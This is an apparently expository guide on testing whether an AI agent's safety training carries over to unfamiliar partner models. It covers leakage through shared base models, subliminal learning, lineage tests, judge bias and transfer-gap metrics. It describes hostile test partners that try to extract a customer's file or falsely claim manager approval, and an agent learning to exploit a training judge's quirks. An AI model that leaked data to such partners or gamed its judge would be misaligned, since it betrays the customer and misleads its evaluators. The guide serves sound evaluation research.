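Suppose the office agent runs on a Qwen model and practised with Qwen and Gemini partners. It will now answer requests from the agents of customers and suppliers, and strangers can write to it too. The developer wants to claim that safety training made it less likely to leak a customer's file to any of them. A reasonable test set, subject to a check of each model's lineage, would be:

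| Partner | Behaviour | Reason for including it |
|---|---|---|
| A current GPT model | Cooperative, asks only for what it needs | Many agent products run on GPT |
| The same GPT model | Tries to obtain the file | The model is unchanged, so a different score reflects its instructions |
| Claude Opus 5.5, in a harness with long-term memory | Cooperative, but keeps returning to unanswered requests | The agent must withstand persistence without malice |
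| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Careless, forwards requests without checking them | It is heavily used, and an attacker could work through it |
| GLM 5.3 Flash, fine-tuned on terse order messages | Cooperative but curt, gives no reasons | Customers may customise their models |
| A small, older Llama model | Cooperative but often confused | Harm can come from misunderstanding |
| A script | Always claims that a manager has approved the request | It stays identical in every future test |
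| An attacker trained against the office agent | Changes its approach after each refusal | It may find weaknesses that the others miss |

Both the trained and the untrained agent should meet all eight partners, and the first six should also make legitimate requests. The tester should report the trained attacker's result on a separate line, because that attacker practised against the agent and isn't a stranger in the same sense. If the hostile GPT model refuses to attack, the tester should record that and try another capable model, because a refusal doesn't test the office agent.

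The developer will adjust the agent in response to these results, and the eight partners will then no longer be held out. The Concordia entrants whose agents had scored markedly higher during development than afterward show why a separate reserve set is worth the trouble. This set could consist of StepFun's Step 5 Preview as a cooperative partner, Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Flash as a hostile one, and the first suitable model released after training ends. Someone who didn't write the original instructions should write those for the reserve partners, and someone outside the training team should keep them.

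The developer tests the final agent with the reserve set once and publishes the result whatever it is. If the agent does badly, the developer can still fix it, but the next version needs a new reserve set.

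## Leakage through shared base models, data and judges

The partners in the office agent's test set are held out only if they are new to the agent. *Leakage* is any route by which a supposedly new partner is already familiar to it. For example, if a customer's assistant were a renamed copy of the Qwen model that the agent practised with, the tester would record safety with a familiar partner as safety with an unfamiliar one.

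To rule out leakage, the tester needs each model's *lineage*, the record of which models and data went into it. The tester should compare a held-out partner with everything that shaped the agent, including its base model, its training partners and any model that wrote its training data. The judge that scored the agent during training can also cause leakage, in a different way.

Leakage will usually make safety training seem to carry over better than it does. It could also make it seem to carry over worse, since the models in Jain and colleagues' security battles were, if anything, slightly less safe with copies of themselves.

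### How a new partner can already be familiar

In the simplest case, the partner is the same *checkpoint* (saved set of weights) under another name. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a company whose chat service secretly runs on someone else's model. The reuse can also be open. The cooperative and hostile GPT partners in the office agent's test set have different instructions but identical weights, so they count as one model.

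Two partners can also be different fine-tunes of one base model. *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (Yoon, Chun et al., 2025) lists several documented cases. NVIDIA made Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Instruct from Meta's Llama-3.1-70B, and OpenR1-Qwen-7B and OpenThinker3-7B are both fine-tunes of Qwen2.5-7B. A tester who sorted models by developer would count Nemotron as unfamiliar to an agent that had practised with Llama.

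A fine-tuned model keeps much of its parent's behaviour, at least on exam questions. Zhang, Safronov and Martin (2026), in *Stemma*, gave 40 random multiple-choice questions to Qwen2.5-7B and its fine-tuned Instruct version, and the two chose the same answer on 32 of them. Qwen3-1.7B, a separately trained model from the same developer, agreed with Qwen2.5-7B on 21. The earlier comparison of Llama variants suggests that fine-tuning may change how a model treats its partner models more than it changes exam answers. A fine-tuned model might therefore behave like an unfamiliar partner, but the tester can't assume that it will.

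Developers often train one model on text that another wrote, so models with separate weights may still have learned from the same teacher. The office agent and its partner could both have picked up that teacher's way of making requests or claiming approval. The agent may even have learned from the held-out partner. In *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, Plaut (2026) trained four models on examples of agent work from 27 different models. Any of those 27 would be a poor held-out partner for the resulting agents.

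Shared post-training datasets are harder to notice, because developers build new datasets out of old ones. In *Tracing the Roots*, Li, Shang and colleagues (2026) traced the sources of 83 popular datasets and found a network of 430 datasets with 971 links. In 17 of the 83, more than 1% of the entries were exact duplicates that had arrived by different paths. In one of them, open-instruct-v1, the share was 46.48%.

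Test material can also enter training data indirectly, through the sources a dataset is built from. Li and colleagues found that a mathematics dataset called Caco-1.3M contained 37.95% of the questions in Omni-Math, a standard benchmark. Its makers had not added Omni-Math themselves, but some of their sources included it. A published set of agent conversations could likewise end up in the training data of both the office agent and its partner without either developer knowing.

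Developers can also leak a partner's habits into training by hand. Suppose they read transcripts in which a GLM partner got the customer's file by splitting its request into three steps, then add split requests to the training scenarios. The agent has now trained against the tactic that worked for GLM, even though it has never trained with GLM itself. Nested selection doesn't prevent this, so the test still needs its reserve set.

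### Traits that pass through unrelated text

A teacher model can pass traits to its students through text that doesn't display them, which makes a shared teacher a bigger problem. Researchers call this *subliminal learning*. In the original 2025 experiment, Cloud and colleagues told a teacher model that it loved owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They discarded any reply that contained anything other than numbers and fine-tuned a student on the rest. The student then tended to name the owl as its favourite animal.

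Cloud and colleagues found this hidden transfer between copies of one model but not between models that started from different random weights. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) reports that Cloud and colleagues also gave a mathematical explanation. If the teacher and student start with the same weights, then under suitable conditions a training step that makes the student imitate the teacher's output also moves the student's weights in the teacher's direction. On this account, hidden transfer does not affect a partner with a different base model, though the partner can still learn openly from what the teacher writes.

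The effect applies to skills as well as favourite animals. *Beyond Owls* (2026) describes a student model that became better at counting letters after training on the answers a more skilled copy of itself gave to unrelated instructions.

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, June 2026) supports the idea that subliminal learning requires a shared base model. The researchers found that telling a model it loves cats has much the same effect as adding a fixed vector to its activations. A student trained on numbers the model generates learns a similar vector. Other base models represent "cat" differently, so the traces the vector leaves in the numbers should have little effect on them.

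Blank and colleagues tested this with preferences for three animals, training Qwen2.5-7B on numbers from OLMo-3-7B and OLMo-3-7B on numbers from Qwen2.5-7B. None of the preferences passed from OLMo to Qwen. In the other direction, the largest rise was from 11.9% to 13.2%, for dogs, and they concluded that there was no transfer. When the teacher and student were both Qwen2.5-7B, the share of answers naming cats rose from 2.0% to 67.7%. The preference didn't pass from Qwen2.5-7B to four other sizes of Qwen2.5 either, so belonging to the same family wasn't enough for transfer.

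In October 2026, Tang and colleagues reported transfer between models with different starting weights, training data, sizes and architectures. For example, a preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs. Many of those pairs are just different sizes of Pythia, a set of small research models. The others pair Pythia with AMD-OLMo-1B, or Qwen2.5 with Qwen3, which has the same developer.

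The 26 pairs also involved a different kind of training. The student wrote its own text and adjusted its predictions to match the probabilities that the teacher gave to every possible next token, instead of training on the teacher's numbers. This gives the student far more information, because it learns from the teacher's raised probability for "bear" even if the word never appears in the text.

In a variant that used only the teacher's most likely tokens, almost nothing passed from a 160-million-parameter Pythia model to a 410-million-parameter one once the researchers excluded animal names from the training signal. Some of this transfer may therefore be ordinary learning about animal words. Companies that sell access to a model tend to return text instead of full probabilities, so this route matters most when a developer owns the teacher or can download it.

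Tang and colleagues also repeated the experiment with number sequences, which is closer to what Blank and colleagues did. They trained students with many different settings and counted the runs in which the student gave the target animal a higher probability than every control student did:

| Teacher and student | Runs above every control | Median rise in those runs, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
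| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia models with the same starting weights but a different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia models with different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 |

Transfer between Pythia and OLMo is real but weak. It appeared in only about one run in seven, but 774 runs beat every control, and chance alone would rarely produce more than 229. Blank and colleagues used a single recipe, with two passes through 10,000 number sequences, and could easily have missed an effect of that size. They also used chat models with 7 billion parameters, while most of Tang and colleagues' detailed experiments used a Pythia model with 160 million parameters and no chat training. In Pythia, the strongest transfer between different models often came after training so long that it damaged the student's general language ability.

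Training settings alone can make the effect appear or disappear. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) trained student models on 25,800 number sequences from a teacher model that favoured cats. When training could change all the weights freely, the student named the cat as its favourite animal 3% of the time. When training could change each weight matrix in only one direction, it did so 87% of the time. Using more examples also strengthened the effect. They also found weak transfer between different base models. Finding no transfer with one training recipe is therefore poor evidence that another recipe would be safe.

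Number sequences are an artificial case, and the office agent would more likely share ordinary prose with its partner. Feng and colleagues describe experiments in which preferences passed between model families through normal answers, even after the researchers removed every answer that seemed to mention the target. Later work attributed this to faint hints left in the text, which people and language models can often spot. If so, the transfer can be explained without a hidden signal, and filtering is harder than it looks.

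These experiments show that a shared teacher could give two models a common trait, even when their developers filter the training text. This could also happen when the base models differ, though less reliably. The experiments don't show that a shared teacher has affected any particular test with unfamiliar partners, and a liking for bears is much simpler than a habit of giving in to pushy partners. A tester who discovers a shared teacher should record the link and count the partner as less independent, but doesn't need to discard the result.

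### Checking a model's lineage

The developer's documentation is the obvious place to start. Licences can also help. Meta, for example, requires developers to disclose that their products use Llama 3.

Documentation can be wrong even when nobody has a motive to hide anything. Kuditipudi and colleagues found strong evidence that pythia-2.8b-deduped, a popular research model, was trained on a version of its dataset that still contained duplicates, contrary to its description. Tang and colleagues found that a set of Pythia models released as having different starting weights didn't have them, so they had to train replacements. Developers of commercial models publish far less, so outsiders have fewer chances to catch such mistakes.

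A tester can trace the sources of post-training data as Li and colleagues did. They used language models to read each dataset's description, papers and blog posts, and to record every source with the evidence for it. They repeated this for each source until they reached datasets that had no known sources or dated from before 2020. People checked the uncertain links.

To compare two models, the tester would trace the origins of each model's datasets and look for common ancestors. Some ancestors are very common. GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, is a direct source for 14 other datasets in the network, and sharing it is weak evidence about how two models treat each other. A shared set of negotiation transcripts would be much more worrying. The method depends entirely on what developers have documented.

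If both models' weights are public, the tester can compare them directly. Yoon and colleagues calculate the standard deviation of the attention weights in each layer of a model, which gives a sequence of numbers from the first layer to the last. They rescale the sequences from models $A$ and $B$ and compute their correlation,

$$\rho = \operatorname{corr}(\hat{S}_A, \hat{S}_B).$$

The sequences for Nemotron and Llama-3.1-70B are almost identical, but it is unclear how high a correlation must be to indicate a shared base model. Most pairs of the twelve models in the study scored between 0.3 and 0.7, while pairs within the Qwen family scored between 0.4 and 0.9, so a score of 0.6 could come from related or unrelated models. Yoon and colleagues allege that Huawei built its Pangu Pro MoE model from Qwen2.5-14B, based on an average correlation of 0.927. They give no error rates for the method,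 so this evidence alone can't establish whether the allegation is true.

*Black-box* tests work without the suspect model's weights. The one by Kuditipudi and colleagues relies on the fact that language models remember the text they saw late in training slightly better than the text they saw early. The tester takes examples $x_i$ from the known model's training data, notes each one's position $t_i$ in the training order, and measures how probable the suspect model $\mu$ finds it. The statistic is the rank correlation

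$$\rho = \operatorname{Spearman}\big(\log \mu(x_i),\, t_i\big).$$

If the developer shuffled the data, an unrelated model should not systematically assign higher probability to later examples, so the exact chance of a false alarm can be calculated. The correlations between training order and probability are typically only 0.001 to 0.1, but they become unmistakable with enough examples. For all but six of the more than 40 fine-tunes of Pythia and OLMo models tested, the chance of getting such a correlation from an unrelated model was at most one in 100 million.

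Stemma, the test by Zhang and colleagues, uses multiple-choice questions instead. Its designers look for questions that the known model consistently gets wrong in the same way and that an unrelated model rarely gets wrong in that way. Right answers are no use, because any good model might give them. The tester puts each of $K$ questions to the suspect with the $C$ answer options in $C$ different orders, and calculates

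$$A = \frac{\text{number of times the suspect gives the known model's answer}}{K \times C}.$$

With 40 questions chosen this way, Qwen2.5-7B agreed with its Instruct version on 39 and with Qwen3-1.7B on only 10. With random questions, the gap was much smaller, at 32 and 21.

An older approach measures how similar two models' outputs are. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) compares that similarity with a baseline from unrelated models. Kuditipudi and colleagues object that two models trained separately on similar data can behave more alike than a model and its own fine-tune. This is a serious flaw when trying to prove that a company copied a model, but it matters less when testing for leakage, because a false alarm caused by similar training data is also a useful warning.

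| Method | Access to the known model | Access to the suspect model | Reported accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight fingerprint (Yoon and colleagues) | Weights | Weights | No error rates |
| Training-order test (Kuditipudi and colleagues) | Training data in order | Token probabilities, or text from which to estimate them | Exact false-alarm rate; strong evidence for all but six of more than 40 fine-tunes |
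| Stemma (Zhang and colleagues) | Next-token scores | Text only | Detects 87.8% of related pairs with 1% false alarms |
| Output similarity (Nikolić and colleagues) | Queries | Queries | Detects 80–90% of derived models; 5–10% of those it flags are false alarms |

A tester who uses Stemma to compare six partners with four models from the agent's training makes 24 comparisons. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 21%, assuming the comparisons are independent. Stemma also misses about one related pair in eight, so finding no match doesn't prove that the partners are unrelated to the training models.

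### What closed models hide

The office agent runs on a Qwen model with public weights, so a tester could use Stemma to check whether a closed partner derives from that model. But the agent also practised with Gemini. Outsiders have neither Gemini's weights nor its training data in the order the model saw it, and they may not be able to get the next-token scores that Stemma requires.

When both models are closed, comparing their outputs may be the only test left. Nikolić and colleagues tested models with at most 4 billion parameters, so the error rates might be quite different for today's commercial models. A company that wanted to hide a model's origins could also detect the test questions and change its answers, which Zhang and colleagues assume nobody does.

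All of these tests check whether one model derives from another. They weren't designed to detect that two models learned from the same teacher, or that two companies bought conversations from the same contractor. Zhang and colleagues explicitly count models with similar training as unrelated. Outsiders can't reliably detect such links between closed models, and a negative result from any of these tests doesn't rule them out.

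Developers could close part of this gap. They can run the training-order test privately on their own models. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest they could also disclose the training order of a harmless part of their data, such as the Wikipedia articles, so that others can run the test. For links that no test can find, developers could at least state which outside models generated training data or scored outputs.

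### When the judge is familiar

A program can check whether the customer's file left the company, but some harms require judgement, and testers often leave that to another language model. If the same model scored the agent during training, the agent may have learned to write replies that the model scores highly even when they are unsafe. For example, the judge might mark any reply containing "I can't share customer data" as safe, even when the agent then describes the file's contents. The trained agent would then look safer than it is, whichever partner it was tested with. Testers would also overestimate the improvement from training, because the untrained agent never learned the phrase.

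Plaut guards against this by training with one judge and testing with another. His agents carried out tasks with simulated tools, such as freeing up disk space without deleting anything important. Qwen 3 32B and GPT-5 mini each scored the runs for safety and helpfulness from 0 to 3. Plaut trained separate agents on each judge's preferences, then had the other judge score them on tasks the agents hadn't seen. On average, 84% of the improvement from safety training remained after later training for helpfulness.

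With this design, an agent gains nothing in the test from a quirk that only its training judge has. It can still benefit from a quirk that both judges share, such as a tendency to overrate polite refusals. Scoring every agent with both judges would show how much the choice of judge affects the results. An agent that scores much higher with its training judge has probably learned to exploit that judge's quirks.

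Even after the swap, one of the four trained models, Qwen 2.5 7B, was from the same family as one of the judges. To check whether models were benefiting from examples of their own behaviour, Plaut kept Mistral NeMo 12B out of the group that supplied the training data. Its results were similar to the other models'.

There is some evidence that judges favour models from their own family. Guo, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *League of LLMs*, had eight models write programming problems, solve one another's and score the solutions out of 100. No model scored its own work. The three OpenAI models gave an average of 79.94 to solutions from their own family and 70.94 to the rest. For the two DeepSeek models, the difference was 0.85 points and could have been due to chance.

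Guo and colleagues acknowledge that OpenAI's solutions may have been better, which could explain some or all of the nine points. The scores that the other companies' models gave the same solutions would show how much. If those models gave OpenAI's solutions 78 and the rest 71, for instance, seven of the nine points would reflect quality and the other two would suggest favouritism.

In *Conditional Accuracy Profiles*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o to write pairs of good and flawed answers, then asked seven models, including GPT-4o, to pick the better one. GPT-4o came sixth, so having written the answers gave it no obvious advantage. An eighth model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, assessed the judges' explanations so that no model evaluated itself. But two of the seven judges were also Claude models, so the assessor wasn't independent of them.

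For the office agent, the tester should use a program to detect harm wherever one can. For other harms, the judge should come from a model family that did not supply the agent, its training judge or any of the partners. A judge related to one partner is a particular problem because it could skew the scores in that partner's column, making the partner look easier or harder to be safe with. If no such family is available, two unrelated judges and a sample of human ratings are a reasonable substitute.

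### A scale of independence

"Held out" suggests that a partner is either new or familiar, but the routes above allow for many cases in between. A short scale makes the differences visible:

| Grade | When it applies |
|---|---|
| Same checkpoint | The weights are identical, whatever the name, prompt or harness |
| Same base model | One model derives from the other, or both derive from the same pretrained weights |
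| Shared teacher or data | The weights have separate origins, but one model learned from the other's output, or both learned from the same teacher, the same post-training dataset or nearly the same pretraining text |
| No known shared lineage | The records for both models are detailed enough to reveal such links, and a check found none |
| Unknown | The records are too incomplete to tell |

The order of the first four grades fits the experiments on subliminal learning, in which transfer was strongest between copies of one model and much weaker between models with separate origins. These grades describe how models are related, and two closely related models can still behave differently. Nearly all language models were trained on some of the same public web pages, so that overlap alone doesn't lower a pair's grade.

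"Unknown" has to be a separate grade because testers can lack evidence of a link either when someone examined good records and found none, or when there were no good records to examine. Testers who treat these cases the same will give the most secretive developers the best grades.

Here is how the scale applies to four pairs:

| Pair | Grade | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B and Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Instruct | Same base model | NVIDIA fine-tuned Meta's model, and the weight fingerprints match |
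| Pythia-6.9B and Pythia-6.9B-deduped | Shared teacher or data | They come from separate training runs on nearly the same text |
| Pythia-6.9B and OLMo-7B | No known shared lineage | Both have public training data, from different collections |
| A current Gemini model and a current GPT model | Unknown | Neither developer publishes the weights or a full account of the training data |

A single test isn't enough to assign a grade. For example, the training-order test correctly finds almost no correlation between Pythia-6.9B and the training order of the other Pythia model, because neither derives from the other. A tester who relied on that result alone would miss that both models were trained on nearly the same text.

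The tester should grade how independent a held-out partner is from each model that took part in the agent's training, then report the lowest grade and any that are unknown. The office agent practised with Gemini, so most commercial partners will have at least one unknown grade.

Adding an OLMo model to the test set would help only partly. Its public records could show whether it had learned from Gemini's output, but not whether Google had trained Gemini on the same datasets. A researcher would need fully documented models in every role to reach "no known shared lineage" throughout. Those tend to be smaller and less capable than the leading commercial models, so a hostile partner might be too weak to threaten the agent.

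## Calculating the transfer gap

The four safety scores from a transfer test can be turned into a measure of how well the training carried over in several ways, which can lead to different conclusions about whether anything was lost. In *You Only Align Once*, Hsing, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained one agent to argue for cooperation, then placed it among teammates from three model families. Their results show how much the choice of measure matters.

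### One trained agent in a team of five

The researchers used the Red-Black Game, a team version of the prisoner's dilemma. Two teams of five agents play ten rounds, choosing Black (cooperate) or Red (defect) in each. If both teams choose Black, each gains 3 points, and if both choose Red, each loses 3. If they choose differently, the team that chose Red gains 6 and the other loses 6. Rounds 5, 8 and 10 count three, five and ten times as much. Before each choice, teammates take turns recommending a colour and arguing for it, then decide by majority vote.

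Hsing and colleagues first had seven models play. Kimi-K2, a large model from the Chinese lab Moonshot, scored highest, averaging 127 of a possible 150 points for the two teams combined. Qwen3-14B scored lowest, with 25. The researchers then had Kimi write example answers for 10,000 simulated games. The answers had to respond to what teammates had said and keep recommending cooperation even after the other team had exploited it. The researchers filtered the answers for quality and fine-tuned Qwen on those that passed.

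The table shows how often teams cooperated in three scenarios left out of training: an abstract version of the game, a trade dispute and a quarrel over shared computer chips. The LLaMA and Mistral figures are averages over the three scenarios, with five runs of each.

| Untrained teammates | Cooperation with no trained agent | Cooperation with one trained agent |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 24.8% | 62.2% |
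| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 65.3% | 92.0% |
| Mistral-Small-3.1-24B | 41.3% | 65.7% |

For now, we assume that cooperation is a safety score and that the middle column is the right baseline. Both assumptions have problems, discussed below. Qwen counts as the familiar partner only because it shares the trained agent's base model. The agent learned by imitating Kimi's answers and never practised with Qwen teammates.

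### Differences between scores

Let $S_1(p)$ be the trained agent's score with partner $p$ and $S_0(p)$ the untrained agent's, and let $f$ be the familiar partner and $u$ the unfamiliar one. The *raw gap* uses only the trained agent's scores:

$$R = S_1(f) - S_1(u).$$

Researchers who work on games use a very similar measure. *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (2026) defines the gap as the average of a cross-play matrix's diagonal cells minus the average of its other cells.

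The raw gap doesn't account for how often teams cooperate without any help. In the Red-Black Game, it is −29.8 percentage points for LLaMA and −3.5 for Mistral, which makes the agent appear to do better with unfamiliar models than with related ones. However, LLaMA teams cooperated in 65% of rounds without any help.

The *safety gain* subtracts the untrained agent's score with the same partner, and the *transfer gap* compares the gains:

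$$G(p) = S_1(p) - S_0(p), \qquad T = G(f) - G(u) = R - \big[S_0(f) - S_0(u)\big].$$

The last expression shows that the transfer gap is the raw gap minus the gap before training. The gains are 37.4 points with Qwen, 26.7 with LLaMA and 24.3 with Mistral, so the transfer gap is 10.7 points for LLaMA and 13.1 for Mistral. The raw gap was negative for both.

The transfer gap is a fair measure only if a point of improvement is equally hard to achieve with every partner, which isn't true near the top of the scale. LLaMA teams had only 34.7 points left to gain, so the agent couldn't have matched its 37.4-point gain with Qwen even if every LLaMA team had cooperated in every round. At least 2.7 points of the LLaMA gap were therefore unavoidable. Hsing and colleagues chose Qwen as the familiar partner because it cooperated so little, which left unusually large room for improvement. The leave-one-family-out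 formula avoids this problem by comparing agents with the same partner, but it requires more training runs.

The *share of the gain retained* is $G(u)/G(f)$, or 71% for LLaMA and 65% for Mistral. This measure is easy to explain, and *Loyal Agents* uses it for its 86.5% figure. It becomes useless when the gain with the familiar partner is small, because the denominator is then close to zero. Hsing and colleagues' experiment on team size, apparently with Qwen teammates again, gives separate results for two of the scenarios. In the trade dispute, one trained agent raised cooperation from 32% to 36% with Qwen and from 64% to 94% with LLaMA, so the share retained was 750%. In the scenario about computer chips, cooperation rose from 38% to 80% with Qwen and from 70% to 92% with LLaMA, a share of 52%.

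### Headroom and odds

Another approach is to ask how much of the possible improvement the agent achieved:

$$H(p) = \frac{S_1(p) - S_0(p)}{1 - S_0(p)}.$$

By this measure, the training achieved 50% of the available improvement with Qwen, 77% with LLaMA and 41% with Mistral. $H$ is also the proportion by which training reduced the harm rate, because the harm rate is one minus the safety score. With LLaMA, for example, defection fell from 34.7% of rounds to 8.0%, a reduction of 77%.

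Physics teachers have used this formula since the 1990s to compare classes that start with different levels of knowledge. *A comparison of normalized gain and Cohen's d for analyzing gains* (2016) tested it on scores from 4,551 students in 89 science courses. Nissen, Talbot and colleagues found that it favours groups with high starting scores, though they cite earlier work that found the opposite bias. LLaMA had both the highest starting score and the highest share of headroom, so some of its lead may come from the formula.

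The formula also assumes that a perfect score is possible, which is doubtful for a team in which the agent has one vote in five. The best achievable result, which Wang and colleagues use, would be a fairer ceiling. Here, a team of five trained Qwens reached 95.6%, and using that as the ceiling raises Qwen's share only slightly, from 50% to 53%. However, no such figure exists for a single agent among LLaMAs or Mistrals.

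The last measure is the *change in log-odds*. The odds of a safe episode are the number of safe episodes per harmful one, and the measure is the rise in their natural logarithm:

$$\Delta(p) = \ln\frac{S_1(p)}{1 - S_1(p)} - \ln\frac{S_0(p)}{1 - S_0(p)}.$$

The changes in log-odds are 1.61 for Qwen, 1.81 for LLaMA and 1.00 for Mistral, so training multiplied the odds of cooperation by about 5.0, 6.1 and 2.7. Comparing changes on this scale requires the assumption that multiplying the odds by a given factor is an equal achievement whatever the agent's starting odds.

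The following table puts the results together:

| Measure | Qwen | LLaMA | Mistral | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final cooperation rate | 62.2% | 92.0% | 65.7% | LLaMA |
| Gain in percentage points | 37.4 | 26.7 | 24.3 | Qwen |
| Share of headroom gained | 50% | 77% | 41% | LLaMA |
| Change in log-odds | 1.61 | 1.81 | 1.00 | LLaMA |
| Final rate divided by starting rate | 2.5 | 1.4 | 1.6 | Qwen |

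Whether the training appears to transfer to LLaMA depends on the measure of improvement. In the same games, it closed 77% of the headroom with LLaMA, against 50% with Qwen, but LLaMA teams gained 11 points less than Qwen teams. The evidence against full transfer is stronger for Mistral, which gained less than Qwen by every measure. The last row, which resembles the paper's headline that one agent "doubles" cooperation, even puts Mistral ahead of LLaMA.

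More data wouldn't remove the disagreement. According to *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data*, a guide for medical researchers, if two things both affect an outcome, the effect of one must vary with the other on at least one of two scales, differences or ratios. Suppose training raises the safety score from 20% to 40% with one partner and from 40% to 60% with another. The gain is 20 points both times, but the first score doubled and the second rose by half. A claim of "no transfer gap" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the scale.

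### Near 0% and 100%

Safety scores are often close to 100%, where the measures are least reliable. Measuring in percentage points makes almost any training look ineffective in that range, as it did with the well-mannered model in the earlier example.

The share of headroom has the opposite problem, because it can make small differences look huge. Suppose the untrained agent leaks the customer's file in 2 of 200 episodes. The share is 100% if the trained agent never leaks the file and −100% if it leaks the file in 4 episodes, yet a difference of two episodes could easily be chance.

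The share can't exceed 100%, but it has no lower limit, so it exaggerates harm from training. Hsing and colleagues also trained an agent on arguments for defection written by Kimi. That agent cut cooperation in LLaMA teams from 62% to 13%, a share of −129%. An improvement of the same size, from 38% to 87%, would give a share of 79%. On the log-odds scale, both changes have a magnitude of 2.39.

Log-odds treat both ends of the scale alike, which is not always what a safety tester wants. Going from 99.5% to 99.9% safe is a change of 1.61, the same as Qwen's, which seems fair because it cuts the number of harmful episodes to a fifth. But an agent that improves from 0.1% to 0.5% safe also changes by 1.61, even though it still causes harm in 99.5% of episodes.

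At exactly 0% or 100%, the log-odds are infinite. This happened in the Red-Black Game, when teams of three trained Qwens and two LLaMAs cooperated in every round of the abstract scenario. A common fix is to add half an episode to both the safe and harmful counts, but the result then depends on how long the test ran. With the 50 rounds in these five games, the change from LLaMA's 62% baseline is 4.1. With 500 rounds and the same percentages, it would be 6.4 for the same agent.

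Even so, the scale suits comparisons across a wide range of scores. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) uses it to compare image classifiers on familiar and unfamiliar test sets, on the grounds that a given gain represents more progress when accuracy is already high. The paper plots ordinary classifiers' scores on both sets and fits a line that predicts a classifier's unfamiliar-set score from its familiar-set score. A classifier counts as robust if it scores higher than predicted. A tester with dozens of untrained agents could fit a similar line to their scores with familiar and unfamiliar partners, but most tests involve far too few agents.

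### The untrained agent in the same seat

All the gains above are measured against the column headed "no trained agent". That column is the right baseline for Qwen because a trained Qwen replaces one of five untrained Qwens, so only the training changes.

For LLaMA and Mistral, two things changed at once. The baseline is a team of five LLaMAs, and the comparison is a team of four LLaMAs and one trained Qwen. The rise of 26.7 points therefore combines the effect of the training with the effect of replacing a LLaMA with a Qwen:

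| Team | Cooperation |
|---|---|
| Five LLaMAs | 65.3% |
| Four LLaMAs and one untrained Qwen | Not tested |
| Four LLaMAs and one trained Qwen | 92.0% |

Hsing and colleagues tested untrained Qwens only among other Qwens, so the middle row is missing and nobody can calculate the safety gain with LLaMA. Bulbulia (2024), in *Methods in causal inference. Part 2*, warns against vaguely defined treatments such as "weight loss", which could come from exercise, illness or an amputation. "Adding a trained agent" is similarly vague when the agent is also a different model from the one it replaces.

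Replacing a model can by itself raise or lower a group's results. Results improved when Huynh and colleagues mixed Claude with Qwen in the game about a shared disaster. *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (2026) compares six mixed teams of three with teams made of copies of each member. All six mixed teams scored lower on coordination, by 3.3 percentage points on average. The assignment of roles also affected scores, as one team scored 5.0% with Gemini as the warrior and 8.6% after the members rotated roles.

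The missing row could reverse the conclusion about LLaMA. If $x$ is the cooperation rate with one untrained Qwen, the safety gain is $92.0 - x$ and the transfer gap is

$$T = 37.4 - (92.0 - x) = x - 54.6.$$

If an untrained Qwen would lower a LLaMA team to 54.6%, which is possible because Qwen is much less cooperative than LLaMA, there is no gap. If the team would instead rise to 75%, perhaps because a different model introduces new arguments, the gap is about 20 points, and the training added only 17. For Mistral, there is no gap at 28.3%.

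A control experiment in the same paper makes a rise seem more plausible. Hsing and colleagues fine-tuned another Qwen on general reasoning problems unrelated to cooperation. Cooperation in a Qwen team was 25% without any of these agents and 41% with one, then fell as more joined, to 31% with five. The uneven pattern suggests that chance played a part.

Hsing and colleagues conclude that the content of the cooperative training explains its effect. The results for teams of five support this well, at 95.6% for cooperative agents and 31% for the controls. The evidence is weaker for a single agent, where the cooperative training added 21 points when measured against the control, instead of 37.

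The baseline is the focal agent before safety training, tested in the same role with the same partners, harness and scenarios. A control agent with unrelated training is a useful addition because it separates the effects of safety training from those of fine-tuning in general.

The baseline games must also start with no history of earlier rounds. In one experiment, Hsing and colleagues waited until a team was cooperating reliably, then replaced its trained agent with an untrained one. Cooperation fell from 92.6% to 64.3%, far above the 24.8% rate in teams that had never included a trained agent. The agents could still see the outcomes of earlier rounds, so a baseline recorded this way would be much too high.

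### What the cooperation rate leaves out

The cooperation rate measures the team's choice, and the trained agent has only one of five votes. When the researchers let it vote but not argue, cooperation dropped from 66% to 38%. Most of its effect came from persuading teammates, so a gain with LLaMA teammates partly measures how easily arguments change LLaMA's votes. Scoring the trained agent's own votes separately would avoid this problem.

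A second experiment used Sugarscape, a simulated world where agents must trade two resources to survive. Populations of 100 trained agents completed 91.5% of their trades, and untrained populations completed 21.6%, though both had instructions to exploit others. This is good evidence that the training carries over to a new task, but not that it holds with unfamiliar partners, because the trained agents were trading with copies of themselves.

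The researchers also mixed trained altruists with untrained agents that had neutral instructions. Trades between the two types succeeded 76% to 83% of the time, while trades among the untrained agents succeeded 30% to 38% of the time, about the same as without any altruists. An overall average would have risen simply because it included the trained agents' trades.

Cooperation is also a doubtful stand-in for safety. In the main Red-Black experiments, the other team defected in every round. A team facing that opponent loses 150 points if it always cooperates and 75 if it always defects. Cooperating still gives the two teams a better combined score, 0 instead of −150. But an office agent that persuades its colleagues to trust someone who keeps exploiting them could be dangerous. Hsing and colleagues acknowledge that spreading cooperation isn't beneficial when the norm itself is harmful.

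### Fixing the measure in advance

Since the measures can disagree, a tester who chooses a measure after seeing the results can usually find a flattering one. Medical researchers have long had this problem too. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guide to reporting clinical trials, cites a comparison of 102 trials with their original plans. In 62% of them, the published report had changed, added or dropped at least one main outcome.

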